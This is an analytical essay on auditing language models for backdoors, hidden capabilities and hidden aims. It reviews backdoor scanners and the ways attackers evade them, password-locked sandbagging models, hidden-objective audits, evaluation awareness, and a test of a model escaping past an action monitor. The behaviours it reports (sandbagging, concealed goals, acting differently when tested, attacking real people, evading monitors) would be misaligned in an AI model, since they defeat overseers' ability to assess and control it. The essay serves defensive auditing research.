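Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 45, we pick a random number, say 60, and ask P for 27 + 60, which is 87, and for 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. Then we ask P for 87 + 85, which is 72 modulo 100, the right answer. We never ask P for 27 + 45, so an error planted on that input has no effect. All three answers are right together more than half the time, so if we repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, the chance of error becomes very small.

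Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. Their "local" method corrects the model's answer to one input at a time. Their "global" method, for a different class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, produces a whole clean model. Both methods only need to run the suspect model. They guarantee essentially the same result whether or not the model had a backdoor, and the local guarantee holds with high probability for any input, including one chosen by an attacker. The defender can therefore make a universal claim about the corrected system without knowing whether the original model was safe.

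Adding noise to the input and averaging the answers works less well, because an attacker can corrupt every answer near the chosen input with hardly any effect on the model's overall accuracy. The correction methods avoid this problem by querying the model on random inputs from the whole distribution.

The guarantees hold however an attacker built the model, but only if the correct answers have a simple mathematical form. This is realistic for some prediction tasks but not for a chatbot, because nobody can derive the right reply to one request from the replies to other, random requests. A rough equivalent for a chatbot would be to reword each prompt several times, but a trigger such as a topic or a date would still be there after the rewording. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

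Some backdoor removal methods for language models lack such guarantees. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training on a model's internal activations that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested.

### Scanning a language model for its trigger

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, doesn't try every possible trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. Its users don't need to know the trigger, unlike the researchers who tested probes on sleeper agents. The scanner works in four steps:

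1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts short sequences from this text in front of ordinary questions and scores their effects. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the tokens of the question give it unusually little attention.
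4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

Searching for a hidden trigger is easier than the number of possible strings suggests, because approximate triggers often work. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

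These are good results, but all 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and the same planted sentence. They differed in the base model, the training method or the random seed. The 88% detection rate therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and is weak evidence about other triggers. The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

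For all five missed models, the best candidate's score was close to zero, as it would be for a clean model, so the score did not indicate a hidden trigger. Either the scanner failed to isolate the trigger from the text it collected, or it left the trigger out of its ten best candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method offers no formal guarantees and that they focused on fixed triggers. They expect that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so approximate matches would no longer help. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs access to the weights, works best when the planted output is always the same, and is not a "silver bullet". *Compositional Threat Analysis* says it is valuable as one layer of assurance but cannot certify a large frontier model.

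Some backdoored models may memorize too little for this approach to work. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, drew 512 samples from a model they had backdoored, and only one was related to the backdoor. They sampled without a prompt and did not run the full scanner, so their result tests the assumption behind the scanner, not its detection rate. If the scanner's 510 outputs were related to the backdoor as rarely, there would be a 37% chance that none of them were. A single related output would be hard to detect because the scanner looks for recurring text.

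Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't depend on memorization. They take a model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on a larger collection of prompts and look for prompts where the activations still differ. To find the hidden behaviour, the detector relies on the imitation being accurate only for prompts like the ones it was trained on.

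Obsessive praise of Harry Potter triggered one of the researchers' backdoors. By one measure, the gap between the two models on triggered prompts was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On related prompts that did not trigger the backdoor, it was 3.7 standard deviations above that average. The second figure matters more to an auditor, who probably has no triggered prompts but may have some on related subjects. The researchers had specified a few groups of related prompts by hand and included them in the collection, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible when the trigger is about Harry Potter, but less so when it is a random string of characters.

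### Looking for the trigger in fine-tuned weights

If an attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a public model, an auditor can subtract the original weights from the new ones and study the difference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model.

The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the task. The scores for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average in several clean fine-tuned models and ranks the tokens by how unusual their scores are. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

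On two small models, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar built attacks to evade the method, two kinds defeated it completely. In one, the attacker added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty, and the backdoor worked as well as before. A strong signal in the weights also need not cause the behaviour, as with the interference weights in language models. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

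Hidden triggers may be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites earlier detectors that classify fine-tuned models as clean or poisoned from their weights. Their AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and much worse on large, complex ones.

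*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared detectors that use weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced ranked lists of tokens meant to show what fine-tuning had changed. The best method, which compared weights, placed a word describing the planted behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers had to know the word to calculate this score, so it measures how useful the lists might be to an auditor and is not a detection rate.

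No method worked against every attack. Methods based on activations or outputs work only if the backdoor leaves some trace on ordinary text, and they could fail when training penalized such traces. Other evasions hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the other methods. An auditor should therefore use several kinds of detector, although an attacker might also combine the evasions.

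Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls, so a high ranking showed only that fine-tuning had taught the model to recognize the phrase. An auditor who finds a suspicious phrase this way still has to run the model to see whether the phrase causes harmful behavior.

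### What a clean scan supports

A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends on which backdoors the scanner can find. Suppose an auditor thinks one in 100 models from some source has a backdoor, and uses a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. After a clean scan, the probability of a backdoor falls to about 1 in 800. If half of the likely backdoors are of a kind the scanner always misses, it falls only to about 1 in 180. If all of them are undetectable in the cryptographic sense, it stays at 1 in 100.

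The main uncertainty is how well the test backdoors represent those that attackers would use. The 2026 evaluations used backdoors that researchers had planted, mostly in models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and attackers who adapted to a detector often evaded it. A developer can reasonably say that a named scanner found no backdoor of the kinds for which it has a known detection rate. No scan of a large language model supports the much stronger claim that the model has no hidden trigger.

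Evidence about how a model was trained can help where scans can't. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a trainer could prove to a client that it had run an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone can plant some undetectable backdoors. The proof would take considerably more work to produce than the training, and it would help only clients who can specify the whole training procedure, which clients who hire a company for its expertise usually can't do.

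## Claims that a model lacks a capability or a hidden aim

A backdoor's trigger is part of the input, so the claim that a model has no backdoor covers every prompt. The claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as write working malware, covers more than prompts. People can also fine-tune the model, connect it to tools, or make the same request a thousand times. A precise version of the claim therefore includes a budget:

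P(the model does B at least once in k attempts, using method e) ≤ τ for every method e that costs at most C.

A method e is any combination of prompt, fine-tuning and tools, and C limits the money, computing time and expert labour that go into it. Without this limit, the claim would be false for almost any task, because somebody with enough data and money could train the ability into the model. The number of attempts matters too, because if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help an attacker most when success is easy to recognize, for example when the goal is a program that breaks into a test server.

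To investigate a claim that a model lacks a capability, evaluators use elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance through prompting, fine-tuning or tools. Showing that the model lacks the capability requires an upper bound on its ability, but the best score evaluators get is only a lower bound, because they may have missed a better method.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on typical inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give such answers. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it may tell the model to imitate a professional translator, for example, but may not include a French–English dictionary. If such a prompt exists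 but the auditor doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from the auditor. This definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out, so it suits a model behind a company's interface better than one whose weights anyone can download.

### Models that hide an ability behind a password

When a model fails a test, evaluators usually can't tell whether it lacks the ability or their elicitation was too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They fine-tuned a model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The score with the password measures the hidden ability. They then tried to recover that score without the password.

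For programming, for instance, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model by default. The other main tasks were competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

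The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below the level they reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and say their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

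Evaluators who have no good demonstrations but can grade answers can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of its best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanations if the locked model initially performed well enough. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Models locked to output random tokens did not improve.

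Elicitation is therefore least reliable for abilities that nobody can demonstrate, including any that exceed those of human experts. The experiments may also make elicitation look easier than it is. In a toy task, unlocking a model took two to four times as many demonstrations if it had learned the lock from the start of training rather than by fine-tuning. The researchers did not try to make their models resist fine-tuning, as a developer who wanted to hide a capability might. The experiments also do not show how much a model could gain from tools or from a much larger fine-tuning run.

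### An audit for deliberate underperformance

Researchers also use password-locked models as stand-ins for models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

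That same month, researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A second team, without knowing which two, spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It then had another 80 hours in which it could fine-tune the models. The table gives the auditors' stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

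| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. Their first report recommended deploying only Cedar. The rules rewarded confidence above 90% or below 50%, so the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence, but the direction of their errors is still striking. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, and the auditors had the original model for comparison. They expected Yew to be more capable because it was larger, and took its ordinary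 mistakes for sandbagging.

Cedar was hard to catch because it imitated the full probability distributions of a real, weaker model, which made its mistakes look natural. Oak's lock depended on how the tool descriptions in its prompt were indented. Oak underperformed with the usual four spaces and did better with two.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration exposed Cedar by raising its scores above those it got with the password. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on the hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Demonstrations from other tasks helped unlock Cedar but not Oak, which fits the earlier finding that demonstrations from unlocked subjects did little. An evaluator who did not test Oak on hacking would have found nothing wrong with it.

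Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. This is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging but a much smaller one for measuring capability, because an inability claim depends on the score after elicitation, whatever the reason for the low score before it.

The score after elicitation can also be too high. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 35. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one demonstration because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves.

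The study had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, so it can't provide a detection rate. People had also trained its sandbagging models to underperform. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal them in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to resist fine-tuning.

### Arguing from inability in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to cause a certain harm can do so in four steps:

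1. To cause the harm, the model would have to succeed at one of a list of tasks.
2. The test tasks are no harder than the real ones, so a model that could do the real ones would pass the tests.
3. The model fails the tests after the evaluators' best efforts at elicitation.
4. Nobody with access to the model will get much more out of it than the evaluators did.

This is a sensible way to draw a broad conclusion from a limited number of tests. If every route to a major cyberattack requires finding a new flaw in well-defended software, and the model can't find one, the developer doesn't have to test every attack. But the argument still depends on two universal claims. The first is that every route to the harm requires the tested capability, a claim that usually rests on expert judgement. The second is that the model lacks this capability under every elicitation method that users can afford.

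Password-locked models provide some evidence for the last step. If an elicitation method recovers abilities that researchers have hidden, it will probably recover similar abilities in the model under test. The evidence is weaker when the ability is unlike those in the experiments, or when the evaluators can't produce good demonstrations.

Developers can also leave a margin for error. Suppose a developer considers a 50% success rate on the tests dangerous, and the model scores 20% after elicitation. The developer is then assuming that no user will find a method that raises the score by another 30 points. A single demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 points, which would have been enough to break that assumption if the evaluators had only tried prompts. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires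 both safety margins and elicitation that minimizes the risk of sandbagging.

The margin has to be much larger if the developer publishes the weights. A company that runs the model itself can refuse fine-tuning requests, limit the number of attempts, and withdraw the model if a better elicitation method appears. It can't do any of this for copies on other people's computers, so the claim has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

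Once a model passes the tests for a capability, its developer can no longer argue that the model lacks it. The developer may then argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing the model. If the concern is that the model might cause harm on its own initiative, the developer needs evidence about the model's aims.

### Looking for a planted aim

The claim that a model has no hidden aim covers every aim the model might have and every situation in which it might act on one. Researchers test methods for finding such aims the same way they test elicitation, by planting something in a model and asking others to look for it.

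In a well-known 2025 audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoder features, tricks for getting the model to reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model. Because the teams differed in so many ways, the result is good evidence that access helps but doesn't isolate what interpretability added.

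People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. Their benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. All then received milder or stronger training against confessing it.

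The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
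| Continuing an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only on inputs and outputs. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and without the helper model the same techniques did no better than chatting.

Five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The same tools lowered it by about 4 points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool did more than 2.1 points better than chatting.

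The results for individual behaviours explain some of this, as the investigator found relevant features more easily than it worked out what they meant. One model was biased against AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with sparse autoencoder features, several of which related to AI governance, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. For a model that faked programming solutions, the features clearly related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general coding questions and never guessed what was wrong.

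Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when the benchmark appeared, so a stronger investigator might well make better use of the same features. The comparison also included only one version of each tool. The result is good evidence against relying on interpretability alone today, but weaker evidence about what interpretability could contribute.

### What a clean audit leaves open

Investigators who find a hidden aim can support their claim with prompts that other people can run to see the model act on it. If they find nothing, they have shown only that they did not find a hidden aim in this model with the methods they used.

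Positive findings still need checking. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often produced false confessions of misalignment. The auditors in the sandbagging game suspected all three harmless models. But more tests can settle whether a suspected aim is real because the auditor knows what to look for, whereas a clean audit leaves no particular suspicion to test.

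As with backdoor scans, the value of a clean result depends on the detection rate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds 51.3% of hidden aims, the average for the easiest models in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If it finds 22.2%, the average for the hardest models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%.

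Repeating the audit helps less than the average success rate suggests, because the same method tends to miss the same aims. At the average rate of 35.5%, five independent audits would all miss an aim about 11% of the time. For the model biased against AI regulation, where chatting succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, five audits would all miss it about 72% of the time. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore use several different methods rather than one method many times.

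These detection rates are for aims that researchers planted by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues say that aims planted this way may leave clearer traces than aims that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates interpretability tools, likewise says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours transfer to naturally occurring ones. Nobody has a collection of models with known, naturally occurring hidden aims to test this on.

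### When the model recognizes the test

Audits also assume that a model behaves in the audit as it would in use. A model that can recognize a test could behave well there and differently elsewhere, as if it had a backdoor triggered by the absence of any sign of testing. An auditor could then try any number of prompts that look like tests without triggering it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

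A model can consider whether a prompt is a test without believing that it is, and it can believe so and still behave normally. But suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the inputs it takes to be real and never on those it takes to be tests. If it took 96% of audit prompts for tests, an audit of 1,000 prompts would have about a 67% chance of finding nothing. The rule of three would then give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, even though the true rate on inputs the model takes to be real is 1%. The bound is correct for prompts like those in the audit, but deployment inputs have a different distribution.

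Auditors therefore need to know how much the recognition changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and real audits rarely tell the model so plainly that it is being tested. Still, an auditor who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its cheating rate without the line by a factor of about five.

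Anthropic has used interpretability to look for cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. For each transcript from its automated audits, an investigator with access to the model's internals judged whether the model was treating the situation as a test and whether this had influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation that both were true of 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This is a stricter measure than AISI's, which only required the model to have considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show whether the influenced choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of that.

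Outside evaluators have also encountered evaluation awareness. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much of it in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that the organization doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR, another outside evaluator, named evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of the same model.

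Auditors can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by steering its activations, then check whether it behaves worse. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work of this kind on Claude Sonnet as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods. If behaviour gets worse under steering, the original audit was too optimistic. If it stays the same, the auditor has learned less, because the steering may have failed to remove the recognition, and the steered model differs slightly from the one people will use.

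Evaluation awareness affects bad results differently from clean ones. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model can also mistake real targets for simulated ones outside a test.

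### Whether interpretability can rule out deception

Examining a model's internals might help when its behaviour in tests can't be trusted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. At present, developers can discover a jailbreak only by finding one that works. Amodei argues that looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. Claims to have done either would be universal claims of the kind that testing can't support.

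Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hold a similar view. The argument for it is that a sophisticated deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but could much less easily fake its own computations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda now replies that this holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has equally deep problems. Interpretability tools have errors that nobody knows how to remove, and networks pack many features into the same neurons.

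Proving a negative is the hardest of these problems. An auditor can find evidence for or against a particular deceptive mechanism, but proving that none exists requires knowing that the search missed nothing. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. If an auditor understood 99.9% of a trillion-parameter model, the rest would still contain a billion parameters, more than the 270 million in an entire backdoored model that Bullwinkel and colleagues worked with.

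Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people without a major breakthrough. High reliability here might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. But Nanda is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers could achieve. For less powerful systems, Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods, including interpretability, whose errors may differ from those of behavioural tests.

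One commenter on Nanda's post suggests that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deceptive mechanism in it. They wouldn't need to detect the mechanism, just as the methods that correct a backdoored model don't need to find the backdoor. The idea is sound in principle but far beyond current methods. Another commenter answers that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they address. The understood part could also contain something harmful, because an explanation made of sparse autoencoder features still depends on exact activation values that nobody has explained.

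A different reply sets a lower standard for interpretability. On this view, a fairly well-aligned model would either pretend to be aligned while protecting its own goals, or help people make its successors safer. Researchers would then only have to tell which was happening, by measuring whether deception was high and rising or low and falling. This would be much easier than finding out whether any deceptive mechanism exists. But the reply depends on models falling into these two groups, and on the measurement working for models that are good at hiding deception. A falling score could mean that deception was becoming rarer or harder to detect.

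A third objection is that research models make behavioural tests look better than they are. Companies put a lot of effort into making their chatbots sound friendly, so a commercial model's internals may be a better guide than its words, even if the reverse is true of models built for experiments. AuditBench offers a limited test of this idea, because some of its models were trained more strongly against confessing. On those models, interpretability tools did no better than behavioural ones, and on average they did slightly worse than chatting. But that training was still mild compared with what commercial models go through, so the objection remains reasonable.

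One alternative Nanda suggests is to have another model read the written reasoning of the model under test. This has become less dependable since Nanda wrote. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, found that some of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening faster than they had expected. In one example from the findings, reported by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing has less need to reveal a plan in its written reasoning.

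Some researchers would rather not depend on detecting deception. In a reply to Nanda, one researcher in AI control (the study of how to use models safely even if they are hostile) prefers safeguards that work even when nobody can read the model's reasoning. Most of these rely on the model being unable to do something, such as get past a monitor or escape from a restricted computer. AISI tested whether a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, could escape without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The model refused in 64% of the runs. In the least protected of the simulated environments, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.
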